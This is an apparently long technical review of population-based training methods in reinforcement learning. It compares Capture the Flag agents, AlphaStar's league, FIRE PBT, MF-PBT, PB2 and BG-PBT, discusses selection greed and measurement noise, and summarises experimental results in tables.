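| Self-play | Copies of itself | The game's own points | 9 |
| Population | Other agents | The game's own points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | Other agents | Evolved | 23 |
| The same with a two-speed memory | Other agents | Evolved | 37 |

For comparison, the game's scripted bots collected 14 flags, and the full agent collected 44 when it trained only on fetch. The largest single gain in the table comes from the two-speed memory, in which one part of the network updates at every step and another updates more slowly. This is a change to the network and doesn't involve populations.

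Evolved rewards also helped a good deal. The comparison between self-play and the population is harder to interpret because agents play with and against a more varied group, the outer loop tunes the hyperparameters, and agents copy better ones, all at once. Thirty agents also use far more computation than one. Fetch measures navigation and teamwork, not fighting over a flag. In games with opponents, however, the self-play agents trained on the game's own points levelled off below strong human players, while the full agents went well past them.

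### The human opponents

Forty people with experience of first-person games played with and against the agents on maps new to both. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Humans beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a partner, and then only about 5 per cent of the time.

Some of this advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, against 559 for humans, and 80 per cent of their tags hit, against 48 per cent for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues made some of the agents' tags fail at random to bring their accuracy down to about human level, the agents' win rate against a team of scripted bots fell from about 100 to 90 per cent, still higher than the humans' rate. Jaderberg (2019) adds in *Capture the Flag*, a summary of the published study,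 that agents also performed well when they trained with reaction times comparable to those of humans. Humans had advantages too, including a sharper picture and finer control.

Two professional games testers then tried to find weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On one complicated map that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and talked throughout to coordinate captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed with every game, they found no strategy that worked reliably. They won 25 per cent of these games, drew 6.3 per cent and lost about 69 per cent.

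The two results measure different things. The random maps showed that the agents could play well in unfamiliar places. On the fixed map, the testers had time to study opponents that had stopped learning. An agent's high rating against players who don't know it is weak evidence of how it will do against someone who has spent hours looking for its habits.

### Rewards that differ from winning

The thirteen reward weights changed during training. Early on, picking up the enemy flag carried a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Agents also defended their own base more often towards the end. A beginner that never reaches a flag cannot learn from captures, so it makes sense that which rewards are useful changes as the agent improves.

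The outer loop could change the size of each reward but not its sign. Jaderberg and colleagues chose the signs in advance, with captures positive and enemy captures negative, for example, and drew only the starting sizes at random, between 0.1 and 10. Changing a reward by 20 per cent cannot turn a positive number into a negative one.

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes an even smaller search that produced some odder rewards. The researchers divided the screen of the video game Pong into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. They gave each region a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received at every step the ball was there. This made eight possible reward functions, and the researchers selected among them for three different goals.

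When agents were selected for winning, the surviving reward function gave a reward only when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, as one would expect. When they were selected for long rallies, it gave a reward while the ball was between the paddles, the obvious choice, but also when the ball got past the opponent. When they were selected for losing, it was zero everywhere. An agent with no reward learns nothing, so it loses at Pong without aiming to.

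Muszyński and colleagues also recall work from 2009 in which a search found a reward that differed from the fitness goal but was still an advantage. How useful a reward is depends on what the agent learns from it, so it need not resemble the goal.

The gap between winning and the internal reward can matter outside training. The outer loop compares agents by wins, while an agent's behaviour comes from its internal reward. If an agent is ten flags ahead with a minute left, another tag will not change who wins, but the agent still receives internal reward for it, so training reinforces the tagging. The outer loop removes rewards that lose matches within the population, but it does not distinguish between two reward tables that win equally often, even if they would lead to different behaviour in another game. These differences are limited when the reward covers thirteen events with fixed signs.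 They could be larger if the outer loop could shape the reward freely.

### AlphaStar and its league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained to handle the kind of attack the testers used. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the highest tier of human players, and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the official game server. Its agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. They then played in a league of twelve learning agents and frozen copies of those agents saved during training. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

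Vinyals and colleagues gave the twelve learners different jobs:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's three factions, trained to beat everybody. They spent 35 per cent of their games on self-play and 50 per cent on past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent went to older main players they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the learner to the imitation of human play.
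- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. After saving a copy, each had a 25 per cent chance of a reset.

An exploiter doesn't have to play well against every opponent. Its saved copies stay in the league, and the main agents keep playing against them until they learn to counter them.

With hundreds of past players, choosing opponents at random would waste most games on ones that the learner already beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose each opponent with a probability proportional to a weight that depends on *x*, the learner's chance of beating that opponent. They called this prioritised fictitious self-play. One weighting, *x*(1 − *x*), is the variance of a win-or-loss result and favours equals. The other is (1 − *x*) raised to an adjustable power, and it favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest. With a power of 2, chosen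 here for illustration, three opponents would share the games as follows:

| Learner's win rate *x* | *x*(1 − *x*) | Share of games | (1 − *x*)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 21% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 21% | 0.81 | 76% |

The league normally used the second kind of weighting. If one past player in a hundred has a trick that always beats the learner, a uniform mixture gives that player 1 per cent of the games, and the learner can ignore it and still win nearly every time. A weighting that favours hard opponents makes the learner face that player more often. But a learner that loses constantly improves little, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used *x*(1 − *x*) instead.

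In smaller experiments, plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but was more forgetful, losing more often to its own earlier versions. A single rating can hide that weakness. In the full league, the main exploiters found it harder to beat the main agents as training went on, and the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mainly of recent ones. Both results suggest that the main agents were improving and not just cycling through strategies. The matches against humans did not settle the question, because AlphaStar played them under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

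### Is a league population-based training?

The Capture the Flag system and AlphaStar's league both train a population of agents that learn by playing one another. The Capture the Flag system is also population-based training in the strict sense, because weaker agents copy stronger ones and then change their settings. The published account of AlphaStar's league describes neither step. Agents in the league play against frozen copies but don't inherit weights from them, and an agent that is reset returns to a model trained to imitate humans instead of copying a better agent.

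Other researchers define population-based training differently. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II program, calls AlphaStar's league "similar to" population-based training. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) uses the term for any method that maintains and updates a population of policies, including league training. That project left out the league exploiters to save computation. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, describe the version of the program that DeepMind revealed in January 2019 as Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents have learned, combined with competition between evolving players.

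AlphaStar's success supports training against a varied and hostile set of opponents, but it provides little evidence about whether a selector can improve how agents learn.

### AlphaZero with a population

Wu and colleagues tested that more directly by adding population-based training to AlphaZero. They used sixteen agents and let the outer loop change two hyperparameters. One was the learning rate. The other was a multiplier *m* on the first part of the training error:

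error = *m*(*z* − *v*)² + the error in the move probabilities

A higher *m* increases the weight that training gives to predicting the winner, relative to predicting good moves. The original AlphaZero weighted the two equally.

In every round, the sixteen agents pair off at random to play each other. Each pair plays an eighth of the usual number of games, so the total stays the same. All sixteen agents then train on all the games. After that, every agent plays six games against every other, and the three with the lowest win rates copy the three with the highest. The copies' settings then go up or down by a fifth.

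A population adds unusually little computation here because its agents all learn from the same games. Sixteen agents need sixteen times as much computation to adjust their weights, but in AlphaZero most of the computation goes into playing games. ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero built by Facebook, used 2,000 graphics processors to play and 8 to train. Sixteen times as much training would raise the total from 2,008 processors to 2,128, an increase of about 6 per cent. The tournament adds 720 games to each round of 10,000 on the full-size board. In most of the 2017 experiments, by contrast, every agent had to produce its own experience.

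On the nine-by-nine board, Wu and colleagues compared the population's best agent with eight programs trained separately under fixed settings or simple schedules. Together, the eight runs used almost eight times as much computation as the population. At most points in training, the population's agent won more than half of its games against all eight. Its learning rate rose from 0.02 to 0.03 and then fell to about 0.003, much like the schedule people had worked out by hand. The multiplier *m* rose to 7.5 before settling between 2 and 4, and the strongest of the eight baselines had also used a value above 1. In a second set of runs with a different network output, one baseline led for a long stretch before the population overtook it near the end.

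Two reduced versions did worse than the full method. In one, agents copied each other but never changed their settings, and within fifteen rounds they all had the same value of *m*. In the other, sixteen agents kept their different settings and never copied each other, so weak agents continued to add poor games to the shared pool.

On the full-size board, Wu and colleagues started with a program that had stopped improving and won 47 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo. They made sixteen copies of it, varied the settings slightly and continued training. The win rate rose to 71 per cent after 30 rounds and 74 per cent after 92, a total gain of about 200 Elo points. Without the population, another 100 rounds brought no improvement.

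However, the gain was measured against a single opponent, and in a game with cycles a program can improve more against one opponent than against others. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better settings. By round 80 the average learning rate was back at 0.00005, the value at which the original program had stalled, and *m* had returned to its starting value of 0.2 after a temporary rise. The changes in between may have been enough to end the stall. The program may also have learned things from games between sixteen slightly different players that it could not learn by playing itself, as happened in McKee and colleagues' flag game. A run with sixteen varied opponents and the original settings would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues ran their reduced versions only on the small board.

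## Can a selector rank learners by how fast they improve?

Every selector described so far compares agents by their current performance. A selector could instead compare improvement rates, meaning how much each agent's score rises for a given amount of further training, or try to predict final scores. These three measures often rank agents differently. An agent that went from 20 to 40 points over the last million steps has a lower score than one that went from 70 to 72. It improved ten times as fast, but neither the scores nor the rates are enough to tell which agent will finish ahead.

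Raw improvement rate is a bad basis for selection because beginners nearly always improve faster than experts. Predicting the final score avoids that problem but requires a model of how each learning curve will continue. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, by Valentin Dalibard and Max Jaderberg of DeepMind, instead introduces FIRE PBT, which compares the improvement of two agents only from the point where both have reached the same score, and only while both train with similar settings.

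### Why the present score misleads

The problem is clearest with the learning rate. Lowering a high rate stops the weights from jumping back and forth, so the score rises at once, but the agent then makes the rest of its progress slowly.

Suppose an agent falls short of 100 points for two reasons. At a high learning rate, the jitter in its weights costs 10 points. The rest of the shortfall is 16 points at the start and halves with every round of training. At a tenth of that learning rate, the jitter costs only 1 point, but the rest of the shortfall shrinks by only about 7 per cent per round. With these invented numbers, two agents that cut the rate at different times would score as follows:

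| Round | Cuts the rate at once | Cuts the rate after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 98.1 |

A selector that compares the agents after one round keeps the first and drops the second, which would have finished ten points ahead. If it compares them after two rounds instead, it keeps the second.

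Jaderberg and colleagues already called population-based training greedy in 2017. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for training image classifiers, ordinary populations lower the learning rate almost from the start, while the usual hand-made schedule keeps it high until the thirtieth pass over the data. Doulazmi and colleagues describe how the error reinforces itself. Agents with lower learning rates win the early comparisons, so the population fills with their copies, and the copies with still lower rates win next. In one of their runs, a population learning to control a simulated humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. In this task, an agent can get stuck with a poor technique such as running on one leg. It must then get worse before it can learn to use both legs, and a low learning rate makes that harder.

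Not every population has this problem. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, the learning rate rose early in training before it fell.

### Parents, children and evaluators

In the table above, the second agent has 89 points after four rounds and gains nine more as soon as its learning rate drops. The first agent, which already has the low rate, gains less than one. A selector could therefore find the more promising weights by training both sets at the low rate for a while and comparing how fast they improve. FIRE PBT sets aside some of its workers, called evaluators, to run this experiment.

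The other workers form two or more sub-populations. With two, one is the child and the other the parent. Both run ordinary population-based training internally, but with different measures of fitness. The child sub-population ranks its members by present score, so it soon settles on greedy settings such as a low learning rate. The parent sub-population ranks its members by how fast their weights improve under the child's settings. Each evaluator repeats four steps:

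1. It copies the weights of the parent member that has waited longest for an evaluation.
2. It copies the hyperparameters of the best member of the child sub-population.
3. It trains with this combination and records the score at regular intervals. The resulting curve determines the parent member's fitness.
4. If the curve is clearly better than that of the child member whose settings it borrowed, the child member discards its own weights and takes the evaluator's.

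Weights pass from parent to child, while each sub-population keeps its own settings. With three or four sub-populations, each is linked to the next in the same way. The final weights have then trained under the settings of every sub-population in turn, and this sequence of settings is the schedule, for example a high learning rate, then a medium one, then a low one.

### How does it compare two learning curves?

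Suppose evaluators train three checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, under the same settings:

| Checkpoint | Scores at successive intervals | Average gain per interval | Gain in the interval after reaching 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55, 66, 71.5 | 8.25 | 5.5 |
| B | 66, 68, 69 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 40, 58, 66, 67 | 9 | 1 |

By starting score, B looks best. By average gain, C does, but only because it began so low and had easy progress to make.

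To compare A with B, FIRE PBT takes the curve that starts higher, here B's at 66, and finds where the other curve first reaches that level. A gets there at its second measurement. FIRE PBT then compares A's curve from that point with B's curve from its beginning, for as long as both have data, which here is one interval. In that interval A rises to 71.5 and B to 68, so A wins by 3.5 points although it began 11 points lower. B's 69 doesn't count because B needed a second interval to reach it.

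Real curves are jagged, and one lucky score could make an agent seem to reach a level earlier than it did. The method therefore fits a smooth curve through each set of scores to find the starting points, then compares the highest original score in each section.

An agent's fitness is the sum of its winning and losing margins against all the other parent members under evaluation. For example, if A beats B by 3.5 and C by 4.5, and B beats C by 1, then A's fitness is 8, B's is −2.5, and C's is −5.5. As in the game-playing populations, an agent's fitness depends on which other agents it is evaluated against.

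Sometimes one curve lies entirely above the other, often because bad settings have ruined one network and its score stays near the minimum. The method then shifts the higher curve down until the two overlap and checks whether it also rises faster. For example, scores of 72, 75 and 77, lowered by 22 points, become 50, 53 and 55. Against a curve of 50, 51 and 51.5, the higher agent wins by 3.5 points. If no shift makes the higher curve the faster one, the pair counts as a tie.

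Passing weights on to the child requires stronger evidence. The method aligns the evaluator's scores with the child's, starting from the point where their performance was equal, and counts how often the evaluator is ahead. A binomial test then gives the probability of that many wins if each comparison were a fair coin toss. This probability must be below 1 per cent, and the evaluator's best score must be higher than the child's. In a one-sided test, seven wins out of seven are enough (1/128, or 0.8 per cent), but nine out of ten are not (1.07 per cent). An evaluator that is not winning can keep training for a while, but the standard it must meet to continue gets stricter as it trains.

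The coin-toss comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the ImageNet experiments, the workers measured their scores every 200 training steps, and a network that is ahead at one measurement will probably still be ahead at the next. Seven wins in a row by one network over another are therefore much less surprising than seven heads in a row.

### Two assumptions, and how they can fail

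Dalibard and Jaderberg state two assumptions behind FIRE PBT. The first is that, when two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues call this assumption "quite strong", and a hypothetical example suggests how it can fail. Two agents controlling a simulated humanoid might both have reached 66 points. One has learned to run on one leg and scores 74, 77, 77 and 77 over the next four intervals. The other is still learning to use both legs and scores 69, 73, 79 and 86. After two intervals, FIRE PBT would rank the first agent higher because it leads by four points, but the second finishes nine points ahead.

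The second assumption is that learning curves are concave when the settings stay fixed, so they rise steeply at first and then flatten. FIRE PBT relies on this to compare two agents whose curves don't overlap. If curves always flatten as they rise, an agent that scores higher and is improving faster must have improved faster still when it was at the other agent's level. But an agent that gets a reward only when it finds the exit of a maze may score 0, 0 and 0 and then, once it finds the exit, 35 and 60. Up to the third measurement, FIRE PBT would rank it below an agent that scores 10, 11 and 12.

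The published experiments test the method as a whole, so they don't show how often either assumption holds.

### The original results

On ImageNet, Dalibard and Jaderberg let the populations change only the learning rate. The comparison schedule came from earlier researchers. It raises the learning rate during the first five passes over the data and cuts it to a tenth after 30, 60 and 80 passes. Fifty workers followed this schedule at different overall scales, and the best one counted. After each experiment, the researchers took the winner's schedule and trained a new network with it from scratch:

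| Method | Workers | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 76.6% |
| Ordinary population-based training | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT, two sub-populations | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT, three sub-populations | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT, four sub-populations | 50 | 76.5% |

Because the new networks inherited no weights, the gap of almost five points between ordinary population-based training and FIRE PBT must come from the schedules, not from copying a lucky agent. FIRE PBT with 22 workers also did much better than 50 workers without it. But it only matched the human schedule, since the difference of 0.1 points is smaller than the variation between repeats. FIRE PBT would therefore be most useful on a task for which nobody has worked out a good schedule yet.

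Dalibard and Jaderberg also trained two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. On both, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final scores than ordinary population-based training and random search. Each method had 50 workers and three repeats. FIRE PBT divided its workers into two sub-populations of 18 each, plus 14 evaluators.

Training fifty workers takes a lot of computing power. One ImageNet run took about four days on one core of Google's TPU chips, so each population used 200 core-days. A population learning to control one of the simulated bodies used 160 core-days on an older TPU and 160,000 days of ordinary processor time, or 438 years on one processor. The method also needed some hand tuning. For the simulated bodies, the researchers looked at how long the child sub-population took to settle on its settings and delayed the evaluations to match.

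### An independent test

In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared FIRE PBT with ordinary population-based training and three variants that predict good settings instead of altering them at random. They wrote their own FIRE PBT code because none was public. *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chebykin, 2026) gives a full account of the experiments.

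On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, methods that were better at finding settings that helped immediately did worse in the end. After about 5,000 training steps, the newest predictive variant, which had cut the learning rate fastest, was ahead. By 10,000 steps, an older predictive variant that cut the rate more slowly had passed it. Ordinary population-based training later passed the older variant, but by then FIRE PBT, which had started out worst, was already in front, and it stayed there until training ended at 50,000 steps.

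FIRE PBT performed best on most of the image-classification tests, and its lead on the main tasks was statistically significant with 22 or 50 workers. This advantage disappeared with eight workers. On a larger image task where it had to tune several settings at once, it only matched the other methods.

FIRE PBT did poorly on most of the simulated-movement tasks, including one with a humanoid. This seems to contradict the original result, but Chebykin used a different learning algorithm, 22 workers instead of 50, and 150 million training steps per agent, a fortieth of the original number. Chebykin explains that favoring quick gains did little harm on these tasks, so patience helped less. Similarly, on a toy problem with no penalty for greed, FIRE PBT found the solution but took longer than the other methods. It also needed about ten times as many evaluations as they did, which noticeably slowed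 training on the movement tasks.

### Noise in improvement rates

Measurement noise may be another reason for the weaker results on movement tasks. An improvement is the difference between two scores, and both contain errors. If each score has a standard deviation of *s* and the errors are independent, the variances add up:

Var(later score − earlier score) = *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*²

The standard deviation of the improvement is therefore √2 × *s*, or about 1.4 times that of a single score. A selector that compares the improvements of two agents uses four noisy scores, so the difference between the two improvements has a standard deviation of 2*s*.

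Suppose again that single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 30, so ten-episode averages have a standard deviation of 9.5. The difference between two agents' improvements then has a standard deviation of 19 points. The improvements of checkpoints A and B above differed by only 3.5 points. To reduce the standard deviation to half of that 3.5-point gap, the selector would need to average almost 1,200 episodes for every score.

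Errors also bias the ranking. If an agent's first score is five points too low by chance, its measured improvement will on average be five points too high, so a selector that ranks by raw improvement favours agents whose first scores happened to be low. FIRE PBT's smoothing partly reduces this bias, but the method then compares the highest unsmoothed score in each section. The highest of twelve equally good readings is typically about 1.6 standard deviations above their average, so this comparison favours agents whose scores fluctuate more.

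These problems are smaller in image classification. An accuracy of about 80 per cent on 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. The original experiments also used the same images to score every agent, so part of the error cancels when a selector subtracts one score from another. This fits the pattern in Chebykin's results, although no experiment has separated the effect of noise from that of greed.

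A longer interval between the two scores helps, because the real improvement grows while the noise in each score stays about the same. But it also occupies the evaluators for longer. If the interval extends to the end of training, the selector can use the final scores and doesn't need to predict anything.

### Selecting at several speeds

Doulazmi and colleagues argue that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly. Their method, MF-PBT, has no evaluators. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The groups that select more often make quick progress, while those that select less often give agents time to recover from a bad start.

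Agents can also move between groups, with different rules for each direction. If an agent in a fast group is doing worse than one from a slower group, it may copy both the weights and the settings of the slower group's agent, since the fast group has probably been too greedy. When an agent in a slow group copies one from a faster group, it copies only the weights and takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. This keeps very low learning rates from spreading to the slow groups.

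After a billion steps, the scores on five simulated-movement tasks were:

| Task | Random search | Ordinary population-based training | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| One-legged hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| Cheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Two-legged walker | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

All three methods used 32 agents, and the figures summarise seven repeats. MF-PBT beat random search by between 6 and 36 per cent. It also beat the ordinary populations, partly because they selected too often. When Doulazmi and colleagues lengthened the interval between selections, the best of these populations came close to MF-PBT's final score on some tasks. But the best interval depended on the task (50 million steps for the humanoid and 25 million for the cheetah), and MF-PBT did well without that tuning. Its results were worse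 when settings could spread between groups in both directions, and also when the groups had no contact.

Doulazmi and colleagues do not compare MF-PBT with FIRE PBT. They cite missing code, missing details about the smoothing, and the cost of the ImageNet experiment.

### Starting again when progress stalls

The restarting method of Chebykin and colleagues selects agents by score, but it uses how fast the population's best score improves to decide when the current way of training is no longer productive.

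After each round of selection, the method rescales all the best scores so far by their average and standard deviation, then smooths them. It restarts if the smoothed score has not risen for several rounds, or has risen by less than one standard deviation over a longer stretch. It therefore needs no task-specific threshold for a good score or a fast improvement. It also compares the population's improvement with the population's own past, rather than comparing the improvement of two agents.

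A restart gives half of the agents new random weights. The others keep weights from the better agents, shrunk to a fifth of their size and with noise added, which preserves some of what the agents have learned while making it easier to leave a dead end. The interval between selections starts at 1 per cent of the training budget and doubles at each restart, so early rounds can favour short-term gains while later rounds allow more time for slower improvement. In tests on four tasks, results fell substantially when the interval stayed fixed.

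Across eight tasks, with a population of eight and the same total computation, the restarting method clearly beat five older variants of population-based training. When each older variant used its best interval for each task, one of the predictive variants scored slightly but not significantly higher than the restarting method, and the other four still scored lower. FIRE PBT came last, probably because eight workers are too few to split into two sub-populations of three, plus two evaluators.

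## How can a controller predict which settings will pay off?

Ordinary population-based training multiplies a copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, even if the last ten agents that lowered that setting all got worse. A controller can instead record the results of each setting it tries and use them to choose the next ones. The controller may be a simple counting rule, a statistical model or, in more recent work, a language-model agent. How well it works depends largely on how it measures success and how quickly it discards old results as the agent changes.

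### Multi-armed bandits

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player who always pulls the machine with the best average so far may miss a better one that started with bad luck. The upper-confidence rule adds a bonus for options with few trials. It picks the option with the highest value of

average payoff + *c* × √(ln *k* / *n*)

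where *k* is the number of choices so far, *n* is the number of times the rule has picked this option, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a controller has chosen among three learning rates a hundred times, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and *c* = 1:

| Learning rate | Times chosen | Average payoff | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
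| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The rule picks 0.0001, even though it has the lowest average, because that average is still uncertain after only ten trials. If the average stays at 0.40, the bonus shrinks enough after six more trials that the rule switches to 0.001.

This version assumes that each option's average payoff stays the same. In training it changes, since a high learning rate that helps early may achieve nothing later. A common remedy is to compute the averages and counts over a sliding window of recent choices.

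### Population-Based Bandits

The rule above treats learning rates of 0.0010 and 0.0011 as unrelated options, although they will almost certainly give similar results. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) replaces the separate averages with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar configurations have similar payoffs. For any configuration *x*, the model predicts a payoff μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), which is larger when *x* is far from the configurations already tried.

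Their method, PB2, keeps the usual exploit step and changes only the explore step. Each copying agent gets the configuration with the highest value of

μ(*x*) + √β × σ(*x*)

which is again a predicted payoff plus a bonus. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 8 points for configuration A, with an uncertainty of 1, and a gain of 6 points for B, with an uncertainty of 3. If √β is 1.5, A gets 9.5 and B gets 10.5, so the first agent tries B. A second agent may need settings before the first has finished. The model can't update its prediction for B yet, but it can reduce the uncertainty, because a result is on its way. If the uncertainty drops to 1, B's value falls to 7.5 and the second agent tries A.

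PB2 ranks agents by score, but it measures a setting's payoff as the change in the agent's score since the previous round. Older results count for less. The model multiplies the correlation between two results by (1 − ω)^(*d*/2), where *d* is the number of rounds between them and ω, between 0 and 1, describes how fast the payoffs change. At ω = 0.2, this reduces the correlation between results ten rounds apart to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

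### What the guarantee covers

An agent's gains over all rounds add up to its final score minus its starting score. Parker-Holder and colleagues argue from this that maximising the final score is equivalent to choosing the settings with the largest gain in every round. They measure the shortfall as regret:

regret = Σ (largest possible gain in the round − largest gain by any agent)

They prove that if payoffs barely change over time, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds with high probability, under assumptions about how smoothly payoffs vary. For example, if total regret were 10 × √*T* after *T* rounds, the average per round would be 1 after a hundred rounds and 0.1 after ten thousand. In the worst case, where one round's results give no information about the next, total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average does not fall.

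The guarantee is therefore strongest when the best settings hardly change, which is when a schedule is least useful. It also applies to long runs, but the main experiments had only about twenty rounds.

A bigger problem is that the settings used in one round affect the gains possible in later rounds. In the earlier learning-rate example, cutting the rate at once gained 10.1 points in the first round, while keeping it high gained 8. Keeping it high therefore added 2.1 points of regret, even though that schedule finished ten points ahead. Unlike FIRE PBT, PB2 also compares gains without first checking that they started from the same score.

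### Results with small populations

Parker-Holder and colleagues designed PB2 for populations of four or eight, which can run on one ordinary computer. They tuned four hyperparameters on simulated control tasks for a million steps. The table gives median scores over ten repeats:

| Task | Agents | Random search | ASHA | Ordinary population-based training | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 4 | 234 | 236 | 223 | 276 |
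| Lunar lander | 4 | 161 | 213 | 159 | 235 |
| One-legged hopper | 4 | 1,638 | 1,819 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 8,094 | 7,899 | 8,893 | 8,179 |
| Two-legged walker | 8 | 240 | 255 | 277 | 291 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 175 | 231 | 247 | 275 |

With four agents, ordinary population-based training did worse than random search on three of the four tasks, and PB2 did best on those three. When the population grew from four agents to eight, PB2's lead over ordinary population-based training shrank from 24 to 5 per cent on the walker and from 48 to 11 per cent on the lander. This makes sense if the model mainly compensates for having too few agents to cover the range of settings by chance.

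PB2 also coped better than ordinary population-based training with a badly chosen range. In one test on the walker, the batch size could be as high as 200,000 steps, which would use a fifth of all the training data in a single weight update. PB2 reached a median score of 203, while the ordinary method reached −12. PB2 can jump to any point in the range instead of moving there in small steps.

A later test was less favourable to PB2. Bai and Cheng (2024), in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with their own method on six control tasks, training until the scores levelled off. With four agents, PB2 beat ordinary population-based training on five tasks, but on two of them by less than 1 per cent. With eight agents, it didn't beat ordinary population-based training on any task. On a two-legged walker, random search beat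 PB2 at both population sizes.

The longer training may explain part of the difference, since ordinary population-based training also overtook the predictive variants late in Chebykin and colleagues' test on pictures of clothes. Bai and Cheng also shortened the interval between selections to a fifth of its length. With four agents on the four-legged ant task, PB2's score fell from 5,000 to 3,010, and ordinary population-based training's score fell from 5,347 to 4,051. Noise is a likely reason for these drops, since it matters more over short intervals.

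Bai and Cheng's alternative, pairwise learning, needs no statistical model. An agent that is doing badly copies a better agent's weights and moves its settings part of the way towards those of better agents. For example, if its learning rate is 0.0002, the better agent's is 0.0010 and the random step factor is 0.5, the new rate is 0.0006. Each move also includes a share of the previous one, which reduces the effect of unlucky comparisons. The method had the highest average score in ten of the twelve comparisons, although each average covers only seven repeats.

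Bai and Cheng credit the method's success to preserving "late bloomers", agents that start slowly and improve later. In their general framework, agents are paired at random, so a mediocre agent can survive if it is paired with a worse one. In their experiments, however, the bottom quarter of agents copied from the top quarter, as in the ordinary version they used for comparison, so the gain probably came from how the settings changed rather than from which agents survived.

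### Choosing the network as well

PB2 works well with three or four hyperparameters, but an ordinary Gaussian process needs far more data as the number grows. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced BG-PBT, which tunes fifteen. Nine concern training. The other six set the width and depth of the agent's two networks, one for choosing actions and one for forecasting rewards, and whether each uses spectral normalisation, a stabilising technique.

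BG-PBT keeps the search manageable by looking for new settings only in a trust region around the best current configuration. The region expands when several suggestions in a row produce agents near the top of the ranking, and it shrinks after several failures. If it becomes too small, the search starts again elsewhere.

Agents can't copy weights between networks of different shapes, so BG-PBT works in generations. Within a generation, an agent that copies another takes both its weights and its architecture. When scores stop rising, the controller proposes a new set of architectures, based partly on the best score that earlier ones reached. Each new network then learns to imitate the action probabilities and reward forecasts of one of the best old agents, a process called distillation. It also learns from its own rewards, and the weight on imitation gradually falls to zero.

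Wan and colleagues tested populations of eight on seven simulated tasks, with 150 million steps and seven repeats:

| Task | Random search (better of two versions) | PB2 | BG-PBT with fixed networks | Full BG-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,780 | 8,954 | 9,352 | 10,349 |
| Cheetah | 10,340 | 8,629 | 9,483 | 13,450 |
| Humanoid | 4,652 | 8,452 | 10,359 | 9,171 |
| One-legged hopper | 943 | 2,027 | 2,511 | 2,569 |
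| Reaching a target | −24.2 | −26.6 | −17.6 | −19.2 |
| Moving towards targets | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Robot arm | 7.7 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

Even with fixed networks, the better model of the settings improved on PB2 on every task. Changing the networks as well helped on five tasks, though only slightly on the hopper, and hurt on the humanoid and the reaching task. Distillation gave the full method extra experience, but Wan and colleagues report that the full method still beat the other automated methods with roughly half as many steps.

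PB2 did no better than random search on four of the seven tasks. On one of them, moving towards targets, the settings tuned by the simulator's developers scored 14.0, well above all the automated methods in the table. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with up to six times the computation of BG-PBT, reached 13.2 on the same task. A single good configuration can outperform a schedule if the population never finds that configuration.

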